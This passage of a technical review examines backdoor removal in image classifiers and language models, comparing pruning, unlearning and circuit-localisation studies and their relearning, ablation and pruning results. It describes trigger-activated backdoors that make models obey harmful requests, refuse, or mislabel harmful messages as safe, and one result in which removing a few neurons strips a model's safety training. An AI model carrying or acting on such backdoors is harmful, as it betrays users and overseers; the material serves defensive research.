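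Min and colleagues ran a similar test but designed the alterations not to affect models without the backdoor. The alterations raised the attack success rate on cured models by an average of 66 points and had little effect on clean models. This is stronger evidence that the cured models had kept something specific to the backdoor.

### Pruned and fine-tuned models compared

In Min and colleagues' tests, pruned models relearned the backdoor about as easily as models cured by further training. On ResNet-18 with 5% poisoning, the average attack success rate after retraining was 84% for Adversarial Neuron Pruning and between 87% and 98% for the four cures that changed weights without the real trigger. On the larger ResNet-50, the pruned models again reached 84%, but those cured with I-BAU or FT-SAM reached only 57% to 58%. Pruning did much better in one case, with 1% poisoning and blended noise,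 where the pruned model stayed at 0.8% while I-BAU, feature shift tuning and BTI-DBF all rose above 95%.

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* repeated the relearning test in 2026 on ten attacks, with one to five poisoned images per attack. The table gives averages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Before any cure, clean accuracy was 90.3%.

| Cure | ASR after the cure | ASR after relearning | Clean accuracy after the cure |
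|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with the real trigger | 0.4% | 10.0% | 87.4% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 17.1% | 51.4% | 86.3% |
| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | 27.2% | 53.0% | 84.6% |
| BTI-DBF | 25.5% | 68.3% | 85.9% |
| SAU | 10.8% | 77.7% | 84.4% |
| Path-Aware Minimization | 12.9% | 45.2% | 83.1% |
| BI-BAU | 3.9% | 12.5% | 84.2% |

Here the pruned models relearned the backdoors less than those cured with SAU or BTI-DBF, although pruning had failed to remove some of the backdoors. The difference was largest for the patch trigger. Five poisoned images raised the attack success rate to only 3.6% after Adversarial Neuron Pruning and 1.7% after Reconstructive Neuron Pruning, but to 96.9% after SAU.

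The first of those figures contradicts the 2024 result, in which five patch images returned a model cured with Adversarial Neuron Pruning to 100%. Pruning lowered accuracy by almost four points in 2026 but by less than half a point in the 2024 test at the same poisoning rate, so it may have removed more of the backdoor from the later models along with more of everything else. But Reconstructive Neuron Pruning did just as well against this attack without lowering accuracy, so heavier pruning can't be the whole explanation.

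Path-Aware Minimization also did much worse than in its original tests. The 2026 researchers attribute this to its reliance on triggers reconstructed by BTI-DBF, which are poor when clean and backdoor features overlap. Their method, BI-BAU, fine-tunes on altered images that the backdoored model assigns to the target class. Extra terms steer the weight changes against the backdoor and protect the weights that matter for clean images.

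The terms that aimed the training at the backdoor made the most difference. In a test on four attacks, ordinary adversarial training left an attack success rate (ASR) of 5.3%, but relearning raised it to 65.7%. With those terms added, the ASR after relearning was 6.8%. Accuracy suffers more when the backdoor task is hard to separate from the clean one. Against attacks built to merge backdoor features with clean ones, BI-BAU kept the ASR after relearning below 9% but lowered accuracy by more than 17 points.

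None of these relearning tests included plain fine-tuning or fine-pruning, so they can't settle the simplest version of the comparison between pruning and unlearning. Zhu and colleagues did not test pruning, and Min and colleagues reported pruning results only for CIFAR-10.

In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared plain fine-tuning with pruning, using a different measure and models that answer questions about images. The attacks trained only the adapter, a small module that passes image features to the language model. They broke the adapter's weight change into its main directions and compared these with the directions from clean training. Most matched to within 30 degrees, but one was more than 70 degrees from any clean direction. Removing such directions brought the attack success rate (ASR) to near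 zero. Keeping only those directions also gave a low ASR, so they were necessary for the backdoor but far from sufficient.

Fine-tuning, fine-pruning, Adversarial Neuron Pruning and Lipschitz pruning all left at least 93% of the weight change along these directions, measured by its squared size, and pruning removed no more of it than fine-tuning did. Yang and colleagues' method, which subtracts the directions, left at most 17%.

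### Relearning speed as a test of removal

Ranking cures by ASR alone can give the wrong order. In the 2026 comparison, SAU left a lower ASR than either pruning method or Path-Aware Minimization, but models treated with SAU relearned the backdoor most readily. Showing that a cure has removed a backdoor therefore also requires testing how few poisoned images and training steps bring it back. The result is hard to interpret without retraining a model that was never backdoored on the same images for comparison, because some triggers are easy to learn from scratch.

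The backdoor existence coefficient cannot replace the relearning test, because the two can disagree. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* reports the coefficient on a scale where a clean model scores 0.50 and the original backdoored model 0.73. For the patch trigger, Adversarial Neuron Pruning scored 0.62 and SAU 0.17, which would suggest that SAU had removed more of the backdoor, but the relearning test indicated that pruning had. This may be partly because pruning leaves the remaining weights unchanged, so the pruned model's activity resembles the original's, whereas further training can change activity throughout the network without making the backdoor hard to relearn.

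Slow relearning doesn't prove removal either. Unlearning with the real trigger trains a model to give correct answers when the trigger is present. This could make the model resist relearning even if part of the backdoor survives, and Abad and colleagues' results suggest that part of it can. With blended noise, the unlearned model in the 2024 test ended at 4.9%, below the 8.1% of the model that had never been backdoored. Unlearned models don't always resist relearning, though. In 2026, a model had unlearned a trigger that imitates a reflection in glass, but two poisoned images with that trigger raised its ASR from 2.6% to 70.8%.

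## Small removable circuits in fine-tuned language models

Language models have far more units than the image classifiers in the last two sections. Llama-3.1-8B, a widely used model from Meta, has 32 layers. Each layer has 32 attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) with 14,336 neurons, which gives the model about 1,000 heads and 459,000 MLP neurons in total. The MLP processes each position in the text separately, and each of its neurons responds to some pattern in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

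A trigger can take over units that normally do something else. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, shows an example from a backdoored text classifier. One attention head normally attends to the word "brilliant" in a review, but it attends to the trigger word "entirely" when that word is present.

Several groups have reported that a backdoor added by fine-tuning depends on very few attention heads or neurons, about 3% of heads in one case and 0.1% of neurons in another. Researchers often call such a set a circuit, meaning the units that together carry out a behaviour. The experiments give good evidence that removing a few units can stop some backdoors, but much weaker evidence that those units store the backdoor.

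### Ranking attention heads one at a time

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, planted three backdoors in each of two models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One made the model label sports news as world news, one made it give a fixed refusal to any request, and one made it obey harmful requests (a jailbreak). They fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, about a tenth of them poisoned, using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices whose product is added to them.

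They then looked for the heads responsible in three steps:

1. Average each head's output at the last word of the prompt over many triggered inputs.
2. Run the model on a clean input, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much more probable the attacker's output becomes.
3. Rank the heads by this effect, set the top ones to zero and measure the ASR on triggered inputs.

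For a clean input $x$ and an attacker's output $y'$ of $|y'|$ tokens, the effect of head $j$ in layer $i$ is

$$P(y' \mid x,\; a_{ij} = \bar a_{ij})^{1/|y'|} - P(y' \mid x)^{1/|y'|}$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the head's output and $\bar a_{ij}$ its average over triggered inputs. The exponent turns the probability of the whole output into an average per token, so that long outputs don't automatically score lower.

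The table gives the ASR after ablating the top-ranked heads. In Llama-2, 32 heads make up about 3% of the total.

| Model and backdoor | No heads | 16 heads | 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, wrong news label | 100% | 29.0% | 9.7% |
| Llama-2, fixed refusal | 100% | 98.4% | 69.5% |
| Llama-2, jailbreak | 75.8% | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5, wrong news label | 91.9% | 59.7% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5, fixed refusal | 100% | 82.4% | 90.6% |
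| Qwen2.5, jailbreak | 78.9% | 66.8% | 54.3% |

Yu and colleagues summarise this by saying that ablating about 3% of heads cuts ASR by over 90%, and they repeat the figure in the later conference version, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*. But only two of the six cases, both in Llama-2, showed a cut that large.

The ranking in step 2 tests whether a head can push a clean run towards the backdoor, while the ablation in step 3 tests whether the backdoor needs that head. In Llama-2's refusal backdoor, one head in layer 30 raised the probability of the attacker's output by about 20 points per token, yet ablating the top eight heads left the ASR at 99.2%. One would expect this if other heads can have the same effect, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's example of two parts that are each enough on their own.

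*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports much larger effects from single heads. In the layers that mattered most, disabling one head cut the ASR by 38% to 60%. That experiment disabled the head by making it attend equally to all earlier words rather than by setting its output to zero, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

### When a different refusal counts as a cure

For the refusal backdoor, Yu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained one exact sentence. *Why Attack Success Rate Gives a False Picture of Backdoor Removal*, a 2026 blog post, repeated the experiment and had another language model label the answers as good, strange, wrong or refused. The author checked 280 of these labels by hand and estimated that the model labelled about 95% of answers correctly.

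On new prompts, ablating 32 heads in Llama-2 lowered the attack success rate to 65.2%, close to the original result. But counting every kind of refusal put the figure at about 99%. In 58 of the 256 answers, the model had switched to a variation on "We are sorry". Ablation did restore some good answers in Qwen2.5, but in both models it also led to more wrong answers and to refusals of harmless requests without the trigger. In Qwen2.5, this damage began with the second head ablated, before the backdoor had weakened much.

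The same problem affects a second method in *Backdoor Attribution*. Yu and colleagues summed the average triggered outputs of the top 32 heads to form a "backdoor vector". Subtracting it from the residual stream at the best layer reduced the ASR to below 5% for all three Llama-2 backdoors and to 0–56% for the Qwen2.5 ones. Vectors built from randomly chosen heads left the ASR above 71% in every case, so the choice of heads mattered.

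In the replication, the best layer for Llama-2 by ASR was layer 20, but 69.5% of the answers there were the same slightly reworded refusal. Layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers, though only 30.5% of its answers to triggered prompts were good, against an expected 65.6%. For Qwen2.5, 20.7% were good, against an expected 73.8%. Measuring ASR by the exact sentence therefore made the backdoor removal look more effective than it was and led to the wrong choice of layer.

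### Learning which units to remove

Ranking heads one at a time can miss units that matter only in combination. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with the one behind *Backdoor Attribution*, searches over all units at once. It defines "neurons" to include every output of the weight matrices in a layer's attention and MLP parts, so there are even more of them than the MLP neurons counted above.

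They planted three backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, again using LoRA and 1,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. A nonsense phrase at the start of a prompt triggered a fixed refusal, and the letters "cf" at a random position triggered a jailbreak. Poetic style triggered the third backdoor, which made the model misclassify news articles that another model had rewritten as poetry.

The method learns two on-off masks over the same network. One defines a cleaned model, which should keep nearly every unit but ignore the trigger. The other defines a backdoor circuit, which should keep very few units but still carry out the attack. Write $M$ for the backdoored model, $C$ for the cleaned one, $B$ for the circuit, $x$ for a clean input, $x_t$ for the same input with the trigger and $y$ for the attacker's output. With $\ell$ as the error between two outputs, the search minimises the sum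 of three terms, the first two averaged over the training examples:

$$L_{\text{clean}} = \ell\big(C(x), M(x)\big) + \ell\big(C(x_t), M(x)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{backdoor}} = -\,\ell\big(B(x), M(x)\big) + \ell\big(B(x_t), y\big)$$

$$L_{\text{size}} = \sum_u \big[\,c_u b_u + 0.5\,(1-c_u) + 5\,b_u\,\big]$$

The first term makes the cleaned model give the same answers the backdoored model gives on clean inputs, whether or not the trigger is present. The second favours circuits that produce the attacker's output on triggered inputs and behave differently from the full model on clean ones. The third adds a penalty of 0.5 for each unit removed from the cleaned model, 5 for each unit in the circuit and 1 for each unit in both. In this term, $c_u$ is 1 if unit $u$ belongs to the cleaned model and 0 otherwise, and $b_u$ is 1 if the unit belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise.

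An on-off choice has no useful gradient, so training cannot adjust it directly. The method therefore stores a number between 0 and 1 for each unit and rounds it whenever it runs the network, but ignores the rounding when it computes the updates. This technique, called the straight-through estimator, keeps each unit either fully on or fully off whenever the network runs during training. The search required the trigger, used 100 examples and took about half an hour.

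The table shows the share of units removed from each cleaned model and the ASR before and after. The last column gives results on prompts from a different dataset.

| Model and backdoor | Units removed | ASR, same dataset | ASR, other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, refusal | 0.42% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0.4% |
| Llama-3.1, jailbreak | 0.13% | 90.6% → 5.5% | 96.1% → 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1, poetry style | 0.14% | 100% → 15.2% | 100% → 30.1% |
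| Qwen3, refusal | 0.18% | 98.8% → 1.2% | 99.6% → 5.5% |
| Qwen3, jailbreak | 0.13% | 85.6% → 6.3% | 89.5% → 6.3% |
| Qwen3, poetry style | 0.08% | 100% → 10.9% | 100% → 6.6% |

The models largely kept their ordinary abilities. No score on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and everyday reasoning fell by more than 3.3 points. For the refusal backdoor in Llama-3.1, the mathematics score fell from 72.5% to 72.0%.

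The cleaned model avoided the fixed refusal and also gave better answers to triggered prompts. Their word overlap with reference answers rose from 2.9% to 52.7%, about the same as the original model's 50.1% before the backdoor was added. This is better evidence that the backdoor was removed than the head ablations gave. On clean prompts, the overlap fell from 80.2% to 72.1%, so the cut did some harm that the ability tests did not detect.

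The poetry trigger was the hardest to remove from both models on the original dataset. The backdoor may be harder to isolate because a style is spread over the whole text, with no single word to recognise. On the other dataset, the remaining ASR was 30.1% in Llama-3.1 but 6.6% in Qwen3, so the type of trigger can't be the whole explanation.

A small percentage can still be a large number of units. Even if only Llama's MLP neurons were counted, 0.42% would be about 1,900 neurons, compared with the 41 channels that Reconstructive Neuron Pruning removed from an image classifier. When Yu and colleagues restricted the *SafeSeek* search to whole attention heads, it removed 3.6% of them and left an attack success rate of 6.6% on the original dataset and 14.4% on the other dataset.

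Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on clean data also worked against this backdoor, reducing the ASR in Llama-3.1 to 0%. The fine-tuned model scored 68.8% on the mathematics test, about three points below the pruned one, but fine-tuning did not require the trigger.

### Weakening neurons with an estimated trigger

A defender who doesn't know the trigger would have to estimate it first, as in the 2019 image experiments. Li, Han and colleagues built DeCNIP for this situation (*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, 2026). It targets jailbreak backdoors planted by fine-tuning or by editing weights directly.

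DeCNIP puts three exclamation marks in front of a set of harmful requests, then swaps tokens one at a time, guided by the model's gradients, to make the model's outputs resemble those it gives to harmless requests. The strings it finds are mostly gibberish and don't resemble the real triggers, but across four attacks and five models, their average success rate for each model was within about three points of the real triggers' rate.

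DeCNIP next compares each MLP neuron's average activity on two sets of requests, harmful ones containing the estimated trigger and ordinary ones, both harmless and harmful. It selects neurons whose activity rises on the triggered requests by more than set absolute and relative amounts, or changes sign by a large enough amount. It ignores sign changes in the part of the MLP that has an activation function. It then multiplies the selected neurons' weights by 0.1. These neurons make up 0.04% to 0.13% of the total, depending on the model and attack.

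On 712 harmful requests, the average attack success rate fell from 65.2% to about 3%. It was similarly low when the real triggers were used to guide the backdoor's removal, so an estimated trigger was good enough for these models. But in 2019, pruning with a reconstructed trigger had failed on a model backdoored with the Trojan Attack.

Li and colleagues compared DeCNIP with seven other defences. A standard pruning method for shrinking models, which doesn't look for the backdoor, left an average ASR of 29.9% and reduced Llama-3.1's score on a programming test from 49.0% to 2.2%. Fine-tuning on safety data had the lowest average ASR of the seven, 22.6%, but left more than 50% on both Llama models. It left less than 4% on the other three models, but reduced the programming score of one of them, Qwen2.5, from 74.8% to 0.4%. DeCNIP changed the programming score by less than three points on average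 in every model.

The description of DeCNIP as pruning is misleading, because it weakens the selected neurons without removing them. The difference turns out to be crucial:

| Model | Measure | No cure | Weights × 0.1 | Weights × 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | ASR | 86.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.1 | Programming score | 48.9% | 47.9% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3 | ASR | 78.5% | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3 | Programming score | 81.0% | 79.3% | 0.9% |
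| Gemma-2 | ASR | 26.5% | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| Gemma-2 | Programming score | 60.4% | 57.4% | 1.6% |

The models could no longer program once these neurons were removed completely. The backdoor was concentrated in the neurons, but pruning them could not separate it from ordinary behaviour. Ordinary behaviour survived a tenfold reduction in their weights, while the backdoor mostly did not. The selection rule requires a large absolute change in activity, so it may favour neurons that are very active in general and that the model needs.

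DeCNIP also accepted an estimated trigger only if it reached 90% of the real trigger's success rate, which a real defender couldn't calculate without having the real trigger. Similar searches can find strings that jailbreak models with no backdoor, so a working string doesn't prove that a model has one. Some of the selected neurons may belong to a general mechanism that lets harmful requests get past the model's safety training.

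### Early layers or late ones

Different methods find backdoors at different depths, though they should agree at least on depth if a backdoor occupied a definite place. Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing and Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, replaced parts of small backdoored models with simplified versions and found that the MLPs in early layers mattered most. Baker and Babu-Saheer (2025), in *Mechanistic Exploration of Backdoored Large Language Model Attention Patterns*, compared clean and poisoned versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and found the clearest changes in attention in later layers, roughly 20 to 30.

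The measurements in *Backdoor Attribution* are similarly inconsistent. Simple classifiers could distinguish triggered from clean inputs with 90% to 100% accuracy using the activity of any layer from layer 1 onwards. The backdoor vector worked best in early and middle layers and had almost no effect after layer 27, but the attention head with the strongest effect in Llama-2's refusal backdoor was in layer 30.

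These results are compatible if a backdoor works as a sequence of steps, in which early layers recognise the trigger, middle layers carry that information to the point where the model starts its answer, and late layers produce the answer. Replacing an MLP, comparing attention patterns and subtracting a vector may each identify a different step. The studies also used different models and triggers, so they don't test this explanation directly.

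### What a small cut proves

If a backdoor works in successive stages, removing one stage is enough to disable it. Suppose 50 neurons detect a trigger, 3 pass the signal on and 500 turn it into a refusal. Removing the 3 stops the backdoor, although they are only about half a percent of the 553 neurons involved. A search that penalises every removed unit, as *SafeSeek* does, will tend to find those 3. The number of units removed therefore reflects the size of the backdoor's narrowest stage, which is useful for pruning but is little guide to how much of the network takes part.

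*SafeSeek* offers a way to check this, because its second mask is used to find a set of units that can run the backdoor alone. For the refusal backdoor, that set contained about 1.7% of units in Llama-3.1 and 6.8% in Qwen3. Removing only 0.42% and 0.18% of units, respectively, stopped the backdoor.

In *SafeSeek*, the cleaned versions of both Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 kept at least 97% of the backdoor circuit, so they still contained almost everything needed to run the backdoor. This contradicts the paper's treatment of the removed units and the circuit as the same set. The units shared by the circuit and the cleaned model made up 1.70% of the network in Llama-3.1 and 6.75% in Qwen3. Yu and colleagues take these small numbers as evidence that the backdoor is separate from ordinary abilities, but the overlap is small only relative to the whole network.

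Suppose the circuit pushes towards a refusal with a strength of 5, a few other units add 3, and the rest of the network pushes towards a normal answer with a strength of 6. The full model refuses, because 8 exceeds 6. Removing the few other units makes it answer normally, because 6 exceeds 5. But the circuit is intact and still refuses when run alone.

The overlap is more informative given the search's penalties. Keeping a circuit unit in the cleaned model added a penalty of 1, while removing it added 0.5, so the size term alone favoured removal. The search still kept nearly all of these units. Ordinary answers may have depended on them, which would mean that the backdoor shared units with normal behaviour. Or the search may have stopped once the backdoor was broken, with little pushing it to remove more units.

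The circuit may be partly a product of the search. Choosing among hundreds of thousands of units to produce a particular output is a form of training, even if no weights change. With enough units, a search might find a set that produces a refusal after a nonsense phrase, even in a model that nobody has poisoned.

### Equally small cuts for ordinary behaviour

Yu and colleagues also applied *SafeSeek* to the ordinary safety training that makes Llama-3.1 refuse harmful requests. Removing 0.32% of neurons raised the share of harmful requests the model obeyed from 0.8% to 96.1% and lowered its general-knowledge score by 5.5 points. This was an even smaller share of neurons than the one removed to stop the refusal backdoor. Ordinary safety training can therefore also depend on a small, removable set of neurons, so finding such a set in a model doesn't show that someone planted a backdoor.

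Small cuts may be enough to remove both safety training and these backdoors because both make the model choose between things it can already do, such as answering and refusing. Fine-tuning then needs to add only a switch, while the rest of the network supplies the behaviour. Li and colleagues found some support for this in jailbreak backdoors. In deeper layers, the trigger made the model's activity on a harmful request resemble its activity on a harmless one, as if the trigger had turned off the model's recognition of harm. A trigger planted during pretraining can also reuse existing parts. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* reports that the heads that process a language-switching trigger overlap substantially with those that normally encode the output language.

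The way these backdoors were planted may also have made them easier to remove. Both *SafeSeek* and *Backdoor Attribution* used rank-16 LoRA, so fine-tuning could change each weight matrix along at most 16 directions. Updating all the weights, or training on many more poisoned examples, might produce backdoors that are harder to remove.

### Why location may not predict the best cure

Accurately locating a behaviour in a model may not show where to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this for factual knowledge in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* Earlier work had used a form of activation patching to locate facts in the MLPs of certain middle layers, then edited those layers to change the facts. Hase and colleagues edited different layers and compared the results with the patching scores. The scores barely predicted which layer would be best to edit, and editing often worked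 well in layers where patching had not located the fact.

Their experiments concerned facts, but the reasoning also applies to backdoors. A change can override a behaviour anywhere between input and output, even at points that played no part in producing it originally. A successful edit therefore doesn't show where the behaviour was stored, and editing the place where it was stored may not work.

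Antoun and colleagues studied language-switching backdoors in the Gaperon models and estimated each feature's importance from gradients, which approximate the effect of removing it. In late layers, a feature can score highly because it helps produce French words, even if changing it doesn't control the backdoor. They therefore used the scores only as supporting evidence alongside direct interventions.

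### Controls for a localisation claim

A low ASR may only mean that the search broke the model. When Yu and colleagues ran *SafeSeek* without the straight-through estimator, the ASR fell to 0% on both datasets, but the mathematics score also fell from 72.5% to 0%, and the general knowledge score fell to 25.9%, about what guessing would give on a four-choice test. Measuring ability on clean prompts reveals this kind of failure, and checking the answers to triggered prompts reveals the reworded refusals from the head ablations.

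Removing random sets of units of the same size would show whether the choice of units matters. Each random set should have the same number of units in each layer as the original set, and the units should be similarly active, since removing a few very active neurons can do more damage than removing many less active ones. *Backdoor Attribution* includes a random comparison for its vector but not for its head ablations.

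Running the search on a model fine-tuned on the same data without the poison would provide a control. If *SafeSeek* could find an equally small circuit that made this model refuse after the nonsense phrase, the circuit in the poisoned model would be poor evidence of where the backdoor was. For DeCNIP, the same control would show whether the estimated triggers and selected neurons are related to the backdoor.

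Repeating the search but excluding the units it chose the first time would test whether the backdoor's location is unique. If removing a second, separate set of units of similar size also stopped the backdoor, neither set could be the only place where it was stored. The cleaned models would also be good candidates for the relearning test that Min and colleagues used on image classifiers, because they retained nearly all of the *SafeSeek* circuit.

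## One pruning test across about 800 poisoned language models

The searches that found the small circuits in the previous section used the trigger or an estimate of it. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) instead pruned roughly 800 backdoored language models without aiming at the backdoor, and compared how fast the backdoor and general ability declined.

The researchers expected pruning to remove the backdoor before it did much damage to the model's general skills. A model learns these skills from varied text, so many parts of the network contribute to each one, and losing some of those parts should do limited harm. A backdoor comes from a short, narrow round of fine-tuning and might form a small circuit with no redundancy. The results matched this expectation for one planted behaviour but not for another.

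### Four behaviours in six models

Hughes and colleagues fine-tuned six models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They planted four behaviours:

- Refusal suppression makes the model obey harmful requests, like the jailbreak backdoors in the previous section.
- Sentiment steering makes it answer the question in an extremely negative tone.
- Misclassification makes it label harmful messages "safe".
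- Entity steering makes it write negatively about one public figure whenever that person comes up.

The triggers for the first three included the word "pls", a phrase stating the year, various names for Joe Biden, and a rewrite of the whole prompt in Gen-Z slang. For most models, 10% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned. The rest included the same kinds of request without the trigger, paired with normal answers, so that the model would learn to show the behaviour only when the trigger was present. For each configuration, the team also trained a control model without the poisoned examples.

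Some backdoors worked better than others. The table gives the ASR, in percent, of the strongest backdoor of each kind and, in brackets, the rate on prompts without the trigger.

| Behaviour | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal suppression | 38 (11) | 22 (13) | 64 (1) | 82 (23) | 79 (45) | 40 (0) |
| Sentiment steering | 83 (2) | 85 (1) | 5 (2) | 71 (1) | 75 (3) | 8 (1) |
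| Misclassification | 100 (13) | 100 (1) | 100 (14) | 15 (1) | 70 (0) | 96 (8) |
| Entity steering | 95 (0) | 63 (0) | 92 (3) | 97 (0) | 55 (0) | 100 (0) |

### Five ways of pruning

Two of the five pruning strategies were structured, meaning they removed whole components, either attention heads or MLP layers. The other three were unstructured, meaning they removed individual weights: the smallest in the whole network, the smallest in each layer, or a random selection. Hughes and colleagues applied each strategy at four levels of sparsity, removing 0%, 10%, 50% or 90% of the units.

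At the same sparsity, the share of weights removed depends on which components are pruned. In Llama-3.1-8B, half of the attention heads hold about 8% of the model's weights, while half of the MLP layers hold about 35%.

The measure of general ability was MMLU, a test of four-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, where guessing scores about 0.25. The unpruned models averaged about 0.58. These are the results at 50% sparsity:

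| Behaviour and pruning | ASR | MMLU after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal suppression, attention heads | 21% → 10% | 0.43–0.45 |
| Refusal suppression, MLP layers | 21% → 7% | 0.43–0.45 |
| Refusal suppression, individual weights | 21% → 2% | 0.30 |
| Sentiment steering, heads or MLP layers | 46% → 26% | 0.44 |

At 90% sparsity, the ASR for sentiment steering rose to between 61% and 81%, while MMLU accuracy fell to 0.24, no better than guessing. Hughes and colleagues conclude that refusal suppression depends on a sparser circuit than general ability does, and that the sentiment backdoor is at least as distributed as general ability. They report no pruning results for misclassification or entity steering, although more of the models had learned these backdoors.

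### How far apart the two declines are

At 50% sparsity, the two backdoors differed less than these conclusions suggest. Structured pruning cut the ASR by 52% to 67% for refusal suppression and by 43% for sentiment steering. MMLU scores fell by about a quarter in both cases, so on this comparison both backdoors declined faster than general ability.

The order reverses when the losses are measured in percentage points. Refusal suppression fell by 11 to 14 points and sentiment steering by 20, while MMLU fell by the equivalent of 13 to 15.

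The paper's reading holds up best after subtracting the score expected from guessing. Before pruning, the models scored 0.33 above chance, and the pruned sentiment models scored 0.19 above it, a loss of about 42%. The sentiment backdoor declined by almost exactly the same proportion. For refusal suppression, general ability fell by 39% to 45% and the backdoor weakened by 52% to 67%, leaving a modest gap. When Hughes and colleagues pruned individual weights, the gap nearly vanished, because the backdoor lost about 90% of its ASR and the model lost about 85% of its ability above chance.

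### What the starting 21% contains

The strongest refusal-suppression backdoors had an average ASR of 54% across the six models, but the average in the pruning experiment was 21% before pruning. So many of the pruned models must have had backdoors that barely worked.

Very different outcomes can produce the same average over such a mixture. Suppose two models out of ten have an ASR of 100% and the other eight are close to zero, so the average is about 20%. The average falls to about 10% if pruning eliminates the backdoor in one of the two and leaves the other untouched, or if it halves the ASR in both. The first result would suggest that each backdoor depends on something that pruning either removes or misses, and the second that the backdoors weaken gradually.

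Some of the 21% may not come from the trigger. The models with the strongest refusal-suppression backdoors obeyed an average of about 15% of harmful requests when the trigger was absent. The set of pruned models was larger, so its rate may differ, but 15% is close enough to 21% to raise doubt about how much the trigger contributed. For sentiment steering, the corresponding rate was under 2%, so nearly all of its 46% probably depended on the trigger.

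Fine-tuning had also weakened some models' refusals in general. When the team appended random tokens to harmful requests, the median token made one backdoored Llama-3.1-8B model obey 53% of them. In a companion post, *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, the same researchers write that naive backdoor training often damages models so much that nobody would deploy them. Pruning may therefore have reduced a broad willingness to obey harmful requests as well as the backdoor. *Pruning for Protection* (2024) found that pruning can make safety-trained models without backdoors more resistant to jailbreaks.

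### Why untargeted cuts are weak evidence of location

Yu and colleagues ranked attention heads by their effect on the backdoor and then ablated about 3% of them. Hughes and colleagues removed half of the heads and do not report choosing them based on a link to the backdoor. Whether a backdoor survives removal like this depends more on how its units work together than on how many there are.

Suppose the cut removes each unit with a probability of one half. If the backdoor needs all of its $k$ units, the chance that it survives is

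$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k$$

and if any one of the $k$ units is enough, the chance is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k$$

A backdoor that sits entirely in one head survives half the time. Across many such models the average ASR would halve, which is close to the fall from 21% to 10% after head pruning. But a backdoor in ten heads, any one of which is enough, survives 99.9% of the time. It would look widely distributed even though it occupies about 1% of the heads in an 8-billion-parameter model. A backdoor that needed all ten heads would almost never survive. The test therefore mostly measures how redundant a backdoor is. A redundant backdoor is harder to prune blindly, but a defender who found its ten heads could still remove it by pruning only those.

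Removing the smallest weights has a different problem, which is that the order of removal has little to do with what the backdoor training changed. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a weight's size depends mainly on the original training. If fine-tuning moves one weight from 0.50 to 0.51 and another from 0.02 to 0.03, pruning by size keeps the first and removes the second, although both moved by the same amount.

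Random pruning would have been a useful baseline, but the paper doesn't report results for it separately. It also doesn't give results at 10% sparsity, the level closest to the successful targeted cuts, which removed a few percent or less.

### Damaged text and the sentiment judge

The sentiment ASR rose at 90% sparsity, even though the models could no longer answer exam questions better than chance. Producing a negative tone may require only a small part of the network, or the measurement may have become unreliable.

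In the benchmark's standard scoring, a language model judges whether each answer is strongly negative, which its instructions describe as "over-the-top negative, doom-and-gloom, or dramatically pessimistic". It can only answer yes or no, so it can't mark text as incoherent. A heavily pruned model often produces repetitive or garbled text, and the judge may have counted some of this as negative. Hughes and colleagues don't report checking for this.

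Damage would instead lower the refusal-suppression score, because the judge decides whether the answer carries out the harmful request, and garbled text usually doesn't. Even if pruning affected both backdoors equally, this difference in scoring could make refusal suppression look more fragile than sentiment steering.

Scores on the untriggered prompts would help to separate these explanations. If the pruned models scored 61% to 81% with the trigger and close to zero without it, the backdoor would have survived. If they scored about the same either way, the trigger would no longer matter, and the models might have become negative about everything or the judge might be misreading broken text. Someone would have to read the answers to find out which.

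### Other pruning tests give a different order

Two earlier studies pruned backdoored language models without targeting the backdoor, and their results don't support a fixed ranking of behaviours. *CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2024; a different Min from the relearning tests) removed the smallest weights. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used Wanda, which selects weights by both their size and how active their inputs are. The table gives the average ASR over the five kinds of trigger that both studies used.

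| Model and pruning | Hostile replies | Fixed refusal | Obeying harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, smallest 35% | 33% → 15% | 84% → 63% | Not tested |
| Llama-2-13B, smallest 35% | 57% → 54% | 90% → 67% | Not tested |
| Mistral-7B, smallest 65% | 53% → 18% | 85% → 58% | Not tested |
| Llama-2-7B, Wanda 50% | Not tested | 84% → 27% | 84% → 86% |

The backdoor that produces hostile replies, which the papers call sentiment steering, was easier to weaken than the other backdoor in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, but harder in Llama-2-13B. It weakened greatly in Mistral-7B, but the model's quality also dropped sharply, with its average helpfulness score falling from 3.4 to 2.1 out of 10.

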